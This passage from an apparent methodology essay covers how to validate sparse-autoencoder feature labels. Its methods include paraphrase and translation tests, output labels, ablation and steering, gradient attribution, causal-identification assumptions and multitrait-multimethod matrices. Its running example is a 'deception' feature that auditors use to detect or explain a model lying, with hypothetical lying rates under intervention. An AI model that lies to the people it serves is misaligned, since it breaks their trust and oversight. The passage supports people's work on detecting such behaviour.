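| Paraphrases of deceptive passages | Fires | The feature depends on particular wording |
| Translations | Fires | It depends on the language or script |
| Near misses, such as honest reports about fraud | Stays at zero | It responds to topic or vocabulary |
| Passages with weak activations | Most are deceptive | The label fits only the strongest activations |
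| Deceptive and honest passages from a second corpus | Fires mainly on the deceptive ones | The label fits only one kind of text |

The paraphrases and translations should come from the same passages so that their results are comparable. If the only passages chosen are ones on which the feature already fires, it will fire on all the originals and probably on fewer of the paraphrases and translations, even if the label is good.

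The rates also need a baseline, because a feature that fires on everything would pass every test that requires firing. Let $h$ be the share of matching passages on which the feature fires, and $u$ the share of unrelated passages of the same kind. The share of the response that survives the change is then

$$R=\frac{h_{\text{new}}-u_{\text{new}}}{h_{\text{old}}-u_{\text{old}}}$$

Karne's figures for Serbian Cyrillic in layer 53, with English paraphrases as the old inputs, give $R = (0.654-0.037)/(0.927-0.055) = 0.71$. For Serbian Latin, $R$ is 0.80. Both values pool hundreds of features, but testing a single label requires enough passages for that label alone. Even with 100 passages, a feature that fires on 65 has a 95% interval of about 56 to 74% for its true rate.

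Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a good example of how to test near misses in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They tested features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a candidate had to stay inactive on ordinary text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and stay active when a paraphrase preserves the reasoning. Inserting a few of the words most associated with a feature into ordinary text measurably raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the candidates, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

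Gemini 3 Pro then tested 248 of the remaining features by looking for counterexamples to their labels, and none passed. It wrote ordinary texts meant to activate each feature to at least half its maximum, and paraphrases of reasoning meant to keep it below 5%. It had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three counterexamples of each kind.

The result is strong evidence against calling these features "reasoning" without qualification. But Gemini also made the final classifications, so the results depend partly on what it counted as reasoning. And a search for counterexamples doesn't show how common they are. A persistent search might find some for almost any label. Running the same search on a feature with a well-supported label, such as the one for Arabic script, would show whether good labels fail this test too. An auditor should report failure rates on a fixed set of passages alongside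 any counterexamples from a search.

### When a narrower label is enough

A label may fail on new inputs only because it is too broad. If a feature fires on the English word "vegetables", its label should name that English word, and a Serbian translation is not a fair test of the feature. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* also warns that some features may correctly respond to wording that a paraphrase removes. Labels often omit limits that someone has already noticed. Of the 70 notes accompanying the hand-labelled features that McCann examined, 39 contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "sometimes".

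A narrower label makes a new prediction, which must be tested on new passages, as Cronbach and Meehl required. Narrowing works best when the failures follow a rule. Suppose a "deception" feature fires on 93% of deceptive passages in English and 65% in Serbian Cyrillic. The label "deception in English" would be wrong about most of the deceptive Cyrillic passages, while "deception" alone would hide the difference. It is most accurate to keep the "deception" label and publish both rates beside it.

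Some gaps have no natural description. Tian and colleagues point to *absorption*, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, stops firing on inputs where a more specific one, such as one for algebra, fires instead. "Mathematics, except where another feature covers it" may be accurate, but nobody could use it to predict activations without knowing the dictionary's other features. Karne similarly raises the possibility that a different feature fires for Serbian in place of the missing one. Testing the related features together would show whether the model has lost the concept or represents it with other features.

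A narrower label can describe a feature accurately without supporting the original claim. Many of the supposed reasoning features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". A label that names those phrases could be accurate, but the features still wouldn't show when the model reasons. Similarly, an auditor can use a feature that detects deception only in English to search English text, but its failure to activate on a Serbian document is no evidence that the document is honest.

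## Whether a label describes what the feature does to the output

A label can predict when a feature fires in every language and genre and still give the wrong idea of what the feature makes the model write. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they raised its activation, the model wrote about war. "Business competition" is a correct *input label* for this feature, and "war" is a correct *output label*. In ordinary text, the feature probably helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

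The input label is about the feature's weights $w_i$, and the output label is about its direction $d_i$. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) therefore compares each feature with the model's vocabulary twice, once to predict which tokens it responds to and once to predict which tokens it promotes. It then tests these predictions by intervening.

For some features, an output label is easier to write than a description of where the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues found a "reputation" feature that fires where the next word is likely to concern reputation. An explainer can describe its effect just by noticing that words about reputation become more likely. Describing where it fires would require working out roughly what the model has computed up to that point, which may be hard if the model is capable and the task is difficult.

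### Removing a feature and forcing it up

Both basic interventions change one feature and leave the rest of the internal state $x$ alone:

$$x'=x+\big(m-f_i(x)\big)\,d_i$$

Setting $m$ to zero removes the feature. Setting it to a high value forces the feature up, which researchers call clamping or steering.

Suppose a model lies on 40 of 100 prompts that give it a reason to lie, but on only 15 after researchers remove its "deception" feature. The feature was then *necessary* for many of those lies. To test whether it is *sufficient*, researchers can raise its activation on 100 prompts that the model normally answers honestly. If the model now lies on 50 of them, raising the feature is enough to cause lying on those 50, given everything else in the model's state. A feature can be sufficient without being necessary, because raising it can make the model lie even if the model doesn't use it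 when it lies on its own.

*Specificity* concerns what else the intervention changes. If removing the feature also ruins the model's arithmetic, the model may lie less because it can no longer work out a convincing lie. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that steering a feature usually has side effects, although properties such as which other features fire alongside it can partly predict them. A feature's intended effect can also vary with context, so *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) recommends checking whether a feature has similar effects in different texts.

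A negative result is harder to interpret. Removing a feature may change nothing because it wasn't firing on those prompts, or because other features compensated. The test can also be faulty. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used a toy model with known features and compared the change in the intended output with the average change in all the others. Its first steering test always pushed in the positive direction. In one check, the matching feature pointed the opposite way, so the push drove the output below zero, which the toy model clips to zero. The measured effect was exactly 0, although the feature did control that output.

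### How hard to push

If a feature never exceeds 8 on natural text, forcing it to 80 puts the model in a state that no text is likely to produce. The later layers were not trained on such states, so their response may be poor evidence of what the feature does at 8. Very strong interventions also make labelling too easy because, as Paulo and colleagues point out, they make the model produce much the same output whatever the prompt.

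They therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by how far the model's next-token probabilities move:

$$\sigma=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_t p(t)\ln\frac{p(t)}{p'(t)}\Big]$$

An intervention's strength is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p')$, averaged over prompts, where $p(t)$ is the normal probability of token $t$ after prompt $x$ and $p'(t)$ is its probability under the intervention. If an intervention gives a share $q$ of the probability to tokens that had almost none before, and shrinks all the others in proportion, its strength is $-\ln(1-q)$. A strength of 0.25 corresponds to a share of 22%, 0.5 to 39%, and 1 to 63%.

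Gur-Arieh and colleagues used strengths of 0.25 and 0.5. When they tried 0.5 and 1 on 800 features, the labels did about equally well, but the text degenerated and no longer resembled the model's normal output.

The kind of effect can also change with steering strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) studied features whose most strongly activating passages suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Under steering, Qwen3-1.7B's output switched to a contemplative voice and Gemma 2 2B's to a collective "we". The paper recommends testing several strengths and comparing each with a push of equal size in a random direction. In all three models tested, steering along feature directions damaged performance on unrelated tasks where random pushes of the same size did not. The size of the push therefore doesn't explain all of the damage, and comparing a feature with a random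 direction can't replace testing it on unrelated tasks.

### Recognising the effect from the label

*Intervention scoring*, which Paulo and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether a label matches how raising the feature changes the output. For each feature, they took 40 prompts and cut each one off at the first token on which the feature fires. For ten of these, they gave the explainer the next tokens that became more likely when they raised the feature, and the explainer wrote a label such as "numbers". For the other 30, the model continued each prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature raised.

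The judge then read each continuation, followed by a statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something. The researchers recorded the probability that the judge gave to the label as the missing words. If $z$ is the label, $g$ a normal continuation and $g'$ one with the feature raised, the score is

$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(z\mid g')-\ln p(z\mid g)\big]$$

Suppose the judge gives the label "war" a probability of 0.0002 after a normal continuation and 0.002 after the altered one. This pair contributes ln 10, or about 2.3. A vague label such as "words" would be about equally likely after either text, so it would score close to zero.

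Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, both wrote the labels and judged them. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, labels for SAE features scored higher than labels for the features of a random SAE and the same labels shuffled among features. Scores were low in early layers and higher in later ones, which are closer to the output.

Each feature had two labels, one written from its inputs and scored by fuzzing, and one written from its outputs and scored by intervention. The two scores had a slight negative correlation, which suggests that some features that look uninterpretable from their inputs have effects that are easy to describe. Because the scores were for different labels, the correlation doesn't show that good input labels are bad at predicting effects.

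A high score is evidence of sufficiency, at least where the feature already fires, but not of necessity, since the model might write about war there without the feature. Paulo and colleagues also ran a version that sets the feature to zero, which is closer to a test of necessity. Neither version tests specificity well, because a judge can recognise "war" in text that has also become incoherent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) addresses this with a steering score based on a judge's ratings of the concept, the fluency of the text and whether it follows the instructions, each from 0 to 2. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any rating makes the score zero. The paper found a gap between how interpretable an SAE's features are and how useful they are for steering.

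### Labels written from outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways of writing a label, each with GPT-4o mini as the explainer:

- *MaxAct* is the usual method, in which the explainer sees the passages that activate the feature most strongly.
- *VocabProj* multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into token scores. The explainer sees the 50 tokens that the feature promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most.
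- *TokenChange* forces the feature up while the model reads 32 random snippets of text. The explainer sees the 20 tokens whose scores rise most on average and the 20 whose scores fall most.

VocabProj and TokenChange would need hundreds of times less computation than MaxAct to label every feature in one test, because they don't search a large corpus for passages.

For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. It failed if the feature stayed at zero on all ten sentences, so pass rates could be well below 50%. For the output test, the subject model continued prompts such as "I think" with the feature forced up or down, and did the same for two random features. GPT-4o mini then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the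 label, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

The table gives the percentage of labels that passed each test. The margins of error are about 1 to 2 points.

| Label written from | Gemma 2 2B, SAE: input | output | GPT-2 small, SAE: input | output | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons: input | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 | 49.2 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 23.7 | 42.8 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
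| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 25.4 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All the data together | 66.6 | 64.9 | 60.4 | 47.2 | 86.2 | 41.8 |
| All three labels joined | 57.7 | 66.9 | 42.4 | 46.9 | 84.9 | 44.6 |

In Gemma, labels based on a feature's inputs did better on the input test, and labels based on its outputs did better on the output test. Giving the explainer the data from all the methods raised the pass rate by 10 points on inputs and 8 on outputs, compared with the best single method. Gur-Arieh and colleagues present this as the general pattern, but it is weaker elsewhere. For GPT-2's SAE features, the three single methods nearly tied on the output test. For Llama's neurons, combining the data made no clear difference on inputs and did worse than VocabProj alone on outputs.

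The combined labels may also do well on the input test partly because they are long. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer label gives Gemini more words to use in its sentences, and one word that activates the feature can be enough to pass. A MaxAct label of the same length would have been a useful comparison. TokenChange has an advantage on the output test because its labels come from the same kind of intervention that the test uses.

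Even in the best output result, a pass rate of 66.9%, the judge failed to recognise many effects. If it recognised some with certainty and guessed the rest, it recognised about half. The test is also fairly easy, because the judge only has to tell the feature's effect from those of two random features, which are usually unrelated. Using closely related features instead would better test the label's specificity.

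Human raters reached similar conclusions. Six graduate students rated labels for 100 Gemma features. They preferred MaxAct labels for describing inputs, VocabProj labels for describing outputs, and labels from the two methods combined for describing both, though VocabProj's lead on outputs was smaller than expected.

The researchers also compared by hand the MaxAct and VocabProj labels of 100 Gemma features whose labels had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the two labels were similar, and in 23% the VocabProj label was a broader version of the MaxAct label. In another 23% the labels described different aspects that made sense together, such as competition and war. In the remaining 13% they had no clear connection. The share of unrelated pairs could well be higher among features whose labels did not pass both tests.

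Output labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Neuronpedia listed some Gemma features as dead because they had never fired on its sample of text. Using prompts built from output labels and promoted tokens, Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated 62% of the dead features they tested in SAEs on the model's main internal state, but only 9% of those in SAEs on the output of each layer's neurons. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and one other token, so they don't show that these features ever fire in ordinary writing.

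Both methods describe a feature's effects through single tokens, so they work better for a feature that promotes words about war than for one that tracks position in a sentence. Later work evaluates what activates a feature separately from what the feature does to the output. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports an input score and an output score for each label, and *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gives separate scores for how strongly an AI agent's chosen features fire, how selective they are and what steering them does.

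### Features that track a behaviour without affecting it

Researchers who want to change a behaviour often look for features whose activations rise and fall with it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) tested whether this method finds the features that affect the behaviour when researchers intervene on them.

Guo and colleagues open with an example in which Gemma 2 9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A method based on activations selected 39 features for this task. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though removing the top-ranked feature altered the model's internal state four times as much. They chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem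 but doesn't show how common it is.

A feature's activations can be misleading about its effect on the output. Suppose two features always have the same value, and the output depends only on the second. The first feature will still be perfectly correlated with the output, with a slope of 1, even though raising it alone has no effect. More text of the same kind can't reveal this, because the two features never differ in it. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves the model's state in a direction in which it never varies across the observed texts, then without further assumptions about the model, statistics from those texts can't determine even whether the output will rise or fall.

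The model's own gradients supply the missing information. A gradient $\nabla F$ gives the rate at which the output $F$ changes as the internal state moves in each direction. If $\Delta(x)$ is the change that an intervention makes to the state, its predicted effect, which they call its *attribution*, is

$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x)\cdot\nabla F(x)\big]$$

For removing a feature at one token, $\Delta(x)$ is $-f_i(x)\,d_i$. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the model per prompt.

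The study compared attribution with a linear probe, which predicts the output from a feature's activation on the last token. It used four models and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and simple addition. For features chosen by activations, the median attribution was 3 to 5% as large as the probe's estimate. In tests that removed single features, attribution predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91 to 97% of cases, while the probe did so in 17 to 35%.

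The probe did worse than chance partly because of the scoring. Many of these features never fired on the last token, so the probe predicted no change, and Guo and colleagues counted that as wrong. The other comparisons don't have this problem. Attribution ranked the feature with the strongest steering effect first in 16 of 28 groups of candidate features, compared with three for the original selection method and one for the probe. Steering was scaled to each feature's highest observed activation. At five times that strength, attribution was off by more than half of the actual effect for most features.

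*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites earlier supporting evidence from a footnote by Templeton and colleagues, who found that the effect of removing a feature correlated much better with attribution than with activation.

Guo and colleagues tested methods of choosing features and did not test labels, but detection and simulation scores have the same limit. They also come from activations on ordinary text, which don't show how a feature affects the output. A "deception" feature with a detection score of 0.95 might promote lying, have no effect on it, or suppress it, for example by making the model add a correction.

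### Comparison with features built from known answers

If changing an SAE feature has little effect on a behaviour, the feature may be poor, or the behaviour may be impossible to control with a small edit. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) separated these possibilities in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* by first building features with a known meaning.

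Researchers tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". The answer depends on three facts: the recipient's name, the giver's name and which name comes first. To build a feature for "the recipient is Mary", they averaged the model's internal state over all sentences with that recipient and subtracted the overall average. To change Mary to Anna, they subtracted Mary's feature and added Anna's. More than 80% of the time, the model then predicted the same next word as when they swapped in the internal state from a real sentence with Anna as the recipient. The same held for edits to the other two facts, so small edits can control this behaviour.

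SAE features did worse. With SAEs trained only on such sentences, changing two to six features could switch the order of the names but only partly change the recipient. With SAEs trained on general text, a clear effect often required changing 32 or more features. These SAEs did no better than task-specific SAEs whose directions stayed at random values.

Makelov and colleagues labelled each feature with the condition that best matched when it fired, such as a particular recipient, and measured the fit by F1. Keeping only the features with an F1 of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing those features caused much of the performance loss that removing all the information would cause. So in this narrow task, features with accurate input labels were often the ones that mattered to the model's performance.

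Their SAEs also learned many clear features for the recipient's name but few for the giver's at a point in the model where both names affected the answer about equally. This is probably because the model represented the recipient slightly more strongly. The lack of a "deception" feature in an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model has no concept of deception.

These results come from a small model and SAEs that the researchers had not tuned thoroughly. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that steering worked two to three times better, and matched supervised methods, when they excluded features with little effect on the output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can beat simple baselines. The poor control in 2024 therefore came partly from choosing the wrong features.

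### What an effect does not identify

Even a strong effect under intervention does not establish every causal claim. A validation metric measures what happened in a test, such as how much the output changed. To identify the cause, a researcher also needs assumptions that rule out other explanations of the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) summarizes this as "Validation is not identification" and argues that papers should state these assumptions, as economists usually do.

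One assumption behind SAE steering is that the dictionary divides the model's internal state into the units the model itself uses. Steering can succeed even if this is false. Lin and Liu cite work in which about a third of the features in a large SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, so a given dictionary is only one way to divide the state. The assumption behind removal is that the intervention takes out everything the model represents about the concept. If it doesn't, the model may lie as much as before even though the feature normally contributes to its lies.

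Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it and list the assumptions. They also propose that authors test each core assumption or state what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. An auditor who says that a model lies by means of its "deception" feature would then have to address, for example, whether a different SAE would split that feature's function across several features.

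In Lin and Liu's audit of ten well-known papers, none had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a validation metric as support for a causal claim without separating the two, three did so partly, and two separated them. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded all ten, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is.

A second audit, in which two coders reviewed 30 papers, again found no dedicated section. It counted between 19 and 26 papers that substituted a metric for assumptions, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. These results are weaker evidence than they seem because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section from the main text would not appear. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (kappa 0.26) and only moderately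 on whether it made the substitution (kappa 0.43).

The argument doesn't depend on these counts, but what it requires depends on the claim. "Raising this feature makes the model write about war" is a causal claim that a steering experiment with good controls tests directly, whether or not another dictionary would divide the model differently. "The model uses this feature to represent war" goes further and needs the assumptions that Lin and Liu list.

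### Labels for searching and sorting

A label used only to search or sort text doesn't need to make a causal claim, because the feature can be just as useful for those tasks even if it has no effect on the model's output. Lin and Liu accept this, since their requirements apply only to papers that use causal language.

If a "deception" feature fires on an answer the model wrote, an auditor can flag the answer for review based on an input label alone. To report that the feature made the model lie, the auditor would have to remove the feature and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

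An output label can even hinder a search. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature whose output label is "war", but someone who used it to look for passages about war would mostly find business news.

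## Comparing several features by several methods

Suppose a feature is labeled "sarcasm", and its activation across a few hundred passages correlates at 0.45 with people's ratings of how sarcastic each passage is. Many researchers would take this as support for the label. Now suppose people also rate the passages for negative tone, and the feature's activation correlates at 0.50 with those ratings. The feature does respond to sarcastic text, but only the second set of ratings reveals that it follows negative tone at least as closely. An auditor who used the feature to search for sarcasm would also collect plenty of sincere complaints.

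Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a general procedure for this problem. A researcher measures several *traits* (what the measurements are supposed to capture, such as sarcasm), each by several *methods* (such as human ratings), and examines the correlations among all the measurements.

### Four kinds of correlation

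Any two measurements in the matrix have the same trait or different traits, and the same method or different methods.

| Trait | Method | What the correlation shows |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Reliability |
| Same | Different | Convergent validity |
| Different | Same | Overlap between the traits, plus anything the method adds |
| Different | Different | A baseline for the other correlations |

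Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

1. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree well enough to be worth pursuing.
2. That agreement should be higher than the correlation of either measurement with any measurement of another trait by another method.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever method measures them.

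The criterion about agreement concerns convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed criterion 2, even though the comparison it requires may sound obvious. In one study of 166 people, an objective measure of effort correlated more strongly with peers' ratings of intelligence (0.46) than with their ratings of effort (0.40).

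Criterion 3 guards against *method variance*, which is agreement between measures that comes from sharing a method. In another data set, observers rated people's popularity and expansiveness (how many others they liked) in a single task, and the two ratings correlated at 0.84. The correlation was only 0.47 or 0.32 when the measures came from separate tasks. A researcher who saw only the 0.84 might have concluded that popular people nearly always like many others.

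Agreement between methods is evidence of validity only if the methods are independent, but Campbell and Fiske treated independence as a matter of degree. They described reliability as agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Two model judges from the same family may share mistakes, so their agreement is closer to reliability. Shared method variance raises every correlation between two methods, including those between different traits, so the gap between same-trait and different-trait correlations is more informative than the level of either.

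### Testing labels with a set of passages

To validate labels, a researcher can treat the labelled concepts as traits and measure each one in the same passages by different methods. One method is to record the activation of the feature with that label, and another is to use annotations by people who haven't seen the activations. The concepts should include at least one close rival of the label under test and at least one unrelated concept, because otherwise it is hard to tell overlapping traits from overlapping methods.

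Here is an invented matrix for three traits and two methods, with reliabilities in brackets and same-trait correlations in bold. The features have a reliability of 1 because recomputing an activation on the same passage gives the same number.

| | Feature: sarcasm | Feature: negative tone | Feature: food | Ratings: sarcasm | Ratings: negative tone | Ratings: food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature: sarcasm | (1.00) | | | | | |
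| Feature: negative tone | 0.35 | (1.00) | | | | |
| Feature: food | 0.05 | 0.04 | (1.00) | | | |
| Ratings: sarcasm | **0.45** | 0.30 | 0.02 | (0.85) | | |
| Ratings: negative tone | 0.50 | **0.65** | −0.03 | 0.40 | (0.90) | |
| Ratings: food | 0.03 | −0.04 | **0.80** | 0.02 | −0.05 | (0.95) |

All three labels show convergence, with correlations of 0.45, 0.65 and 0.80. "Negative tone" and "food" also meet the other criteria. "Sarcasm" fails criterion 2, because its correlation of 0.45 is lower than the correlation of 0.50 between the sarcasm feature and ratings of negative tone. Correcting for unreliability gives 0.49 and 0.53, so noisier ratings of sarcasm don't explain the failure.

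Method variance isn't the cause either. The sarcasm feature agrees better with ratings of sarcasm (0.45) than with the negative-tone feature (0.35). In every comparison, sarcasm is associated with negative tone, and neither is associated with food.

The matrix also suggests that the feature responds to both sarcasm and negative tone. If it followed negative tone only because sarcastic passages tend to be negative, its correlation with negative tone would be about 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18, but it is 0.50. If it followed sarcasm only because negative passages tend to be sarcastic, its correlation with sarcasm would be about 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, but it is 0.45. "Sarcastic or negative remarks" would be a better label, though it would need testing on new passages.

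With 400 passages, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 0.14 for the small gap between 0.45 and 0.50. Showing that negative tone really scores higher would take roughly 1,300 passages. But the label "sarcasm" fails even if the two score the same, because readers would expect sarcasm to score clearly higher.

### What a probe adds

Campbell and Fiske list three possible reasons why two methods disagree about a trait: neither method measures it well, one of them measures something else, or the trait isn't a single thing. Two methods alone often can't show which reason applies, so it helps to add a *probe*, a small classifier trained on labelled passages to recognise a concept from the model's whole internal state at one layer.

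Suppose a sarcasm probe's scores on new passages correlate at 0.75 with ratings of sarcasm and at 0.42 with ratings of negative tone. The model's internal state then contains information that separates the two concepts, and the SAE feature does not isolate it. If the probe separated the two concepts as poorly as the feature does, the researcher would have more reason to doubt that the model represents sarcasm separately, or that the raters agree on what sarcasm is.

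A probe isn't fully independent of the other methods. It uses the same internal state as the SAE, and if it is trained on the same people's annotations, it will reproduce their mistakes. Training it on a separate source of labels, such as posts whose authors marked them as sarcastic, would reduce the problem.

The observers who rated popularity and expansiveness together show why it is risky to ask one person to rate a passage for both sarcasm and negative tone on the same form. Having a different group rate each concept would keep a rater's impression of one from affecting their rating of the other.

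What the researcher correlates also matters. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two automatic methods of scoring psychological traits in online posts. For a given trait, the two methods' scores correlated across posts at only 0.06 on average. Within a single post, their scores correlated across traits at 0.71 on average. The paper attributes the low figure to differences in calibration, but differences in scale and average level don't affect a correlation, so calibration can't be the whole explanation. The scores within a post could agree simply because both methods score some traits high in nearly every post. A label predicts which passages will activate a feature, so testing it requires correlations across passages.

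General differences between passages can inflate all the correlations. *EviDial* (2026) used five methods to judge whether each of nine depression symptoms could be assessed. The average correlation was 0.738 for the same symptom under different methods and 0.309 for different symptoms under the same method. Subtracting each participant's average lowered these to 0.620 and −0.069. Much of the apparent overlap between symptoms therefore reflected general differences between participants. Passage length could similarly inflate correlations between feature activations, since a long passage gives every feature more chances to fire. Using passages of equal length would prevent this.

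### Testing scores with a set of features

The same procedure can test the scores that judges give to labels. The objects are then features, each with one fixed label, and the traits are properties of the label, such as its accuracy about inputs and its accuracy about effects on the output. The methods are different combinations of judge and task:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about inputs | Predicts which passages make the feature fire | Writes sentences that should make it fire |
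| Accuracy about output effects | Picks out the text written with the feature raised | Predicts which tokens become more likely |

If the scores are valid, judge A's scores for inputs should correlate more strongly with judge B's scores for inputs than with A's own scores for effects. If A's two sets of scores correlate more strongly with each other, they may depend more on how A interprets labels than on what each test is supposed to measure. In a full version, every judge would do every task, so that researchers could separate the judge's influence from the task's.

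The existing evidence covers only parts of this design. The simulation, fuzzing and detection scores that Paulo and colleagues compared all concern inputs. Their comparison of fuzzing with intervention scores doesn't belong in the matrix, because each test scored a different label. Campbell and Fiske warned that such values can be deceptive in isolation. The agreement between simulation and fuzzing would be much less impressive if fuzzing scores correlated just as strongly with a test of something else.

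A matrix for judges of generated text shows what can go wrong. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, introduced a framework called MetricEval and applied it to news summaries by 17 systems. Three experts had rated the summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same four qualities. Averaging the published correlations gives these figures:

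| Correlation between | Average |
|---|---|
| The same quality, different raters | 0.62 |
| Different qualities, different raters | 0.59 |
| Different qualities, all by GPT-3.5 | 0.73 |
| Different qualities, all by GPT-4 | 0.71 |
| Different qualities, all by the experts | 0.52 |

The convergence of 0.62 is barely higher than the 0.59 for different qualities, though it would look good alone. GPT-4's coherence scores correlated at 0.65 with the experts' ratings of coherence, but at 0.75 with their ratings of fluency and also of relevance. Some of this overlap may be real, because good systems tend to be good at everything, but that doesn't explain why each model's scores for different qualities correlated more strongly with each other than with other raters' scores for the same quality. The comparison is noisy because it covers only 17 systems, and both models are now old. The result is therefore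 a reason to run the same check on current judges, not evidence that they would fail it.

The experts weren't perfect either. In a separate matrix that Xiao and colleagues made for the three experts, each expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, almost as strongly as different experts' ratings of the same quality. A factor model estimated the correlation between the two underlying qualities at 0.86. A researcher who used these ratings as a standard might therefore train an automatic judge to confuse coherence with relevance.

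### Fifty-six benchmarks

The largest recent study of this kind concerns benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and correlated the model rankings they produced. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave results that depended on output format. The rest didn't form a complete matrix of concepts and methods, because nobody had designed them to.

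Safety benchmarks often failed to converge. Two benchmarks for the same concept (refusal, unsafe-content detection or bias) could rank the models in unrelated or even opposite orders. Benchmarks for reasoning and knowledge did converge, but they correlated about as strongly across the two concepts as within them. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability, which could produce this result even if the benchmarks measure different skills.

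Sharing a format predicted a larger increase in the correlation between two benchmarks than sharing a concept did. The researchers predicted this correlation from whether the benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a format (multiple choice, free response with exact matching, or free response scored by a model judge). The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. Similarly, a benchmark's results for gender bias resembled its own results for racial bias more than they resembled another benchmark's results for gender bias.

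To find out whether a single benchmark has the wrong name, Desai and colleagues subtract its average correlation with benchmarks for its own concept from its average correlation with benchmarks for a rival concept:

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}|\rho(x,b)|-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}|\rho(x,a)|$$

Here $x$ is the benchmark under test, $A$ is the set of other benchmarks for its own concept, $B$ is the set for the rival concept, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. A positive result favours the rival. For the accuracy score of BBQ, a bias benchmark, with reasoning as the rival, the result was 0.15, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly. For OR-Bench,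 which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, the results were between −0.62 and −0.52 against three rival concepts, so the test gave no reason to reject its name.

This calculation would also work for a feature label. The sarcasm feature takes the place of $x$, $A$ contains several measures of sarcasm, and $B$ contains several measures of negative tone. With only the human ratings from the invented matrix, the result is 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05.

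### Many features with one label

A label can also fail to distinguish its feature from other features. McCann calls this *descriptive collision*. In his hand-labelled collection, 82% of the 722 features shared their label with at least one other feature, and 40% shared it with at least nine others.

McCann measures how much a label narrows down the choice of feature in *bits*, where each bit halves the number of candidates. If $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ is the number with label $a$, the average label provides

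$$\log_2 N-\sum_a\frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Identifying one feature among 722 takes 9.50 bits, and the labels provided 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features. The problem is smaller for a reader who knows which model and layer a feature comes from. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 are spread over at least two layers, so knowing the layer would narrow the choice for those 60. It wouldn't help with the label "he", because all nine features with that label come from the same place in a model.

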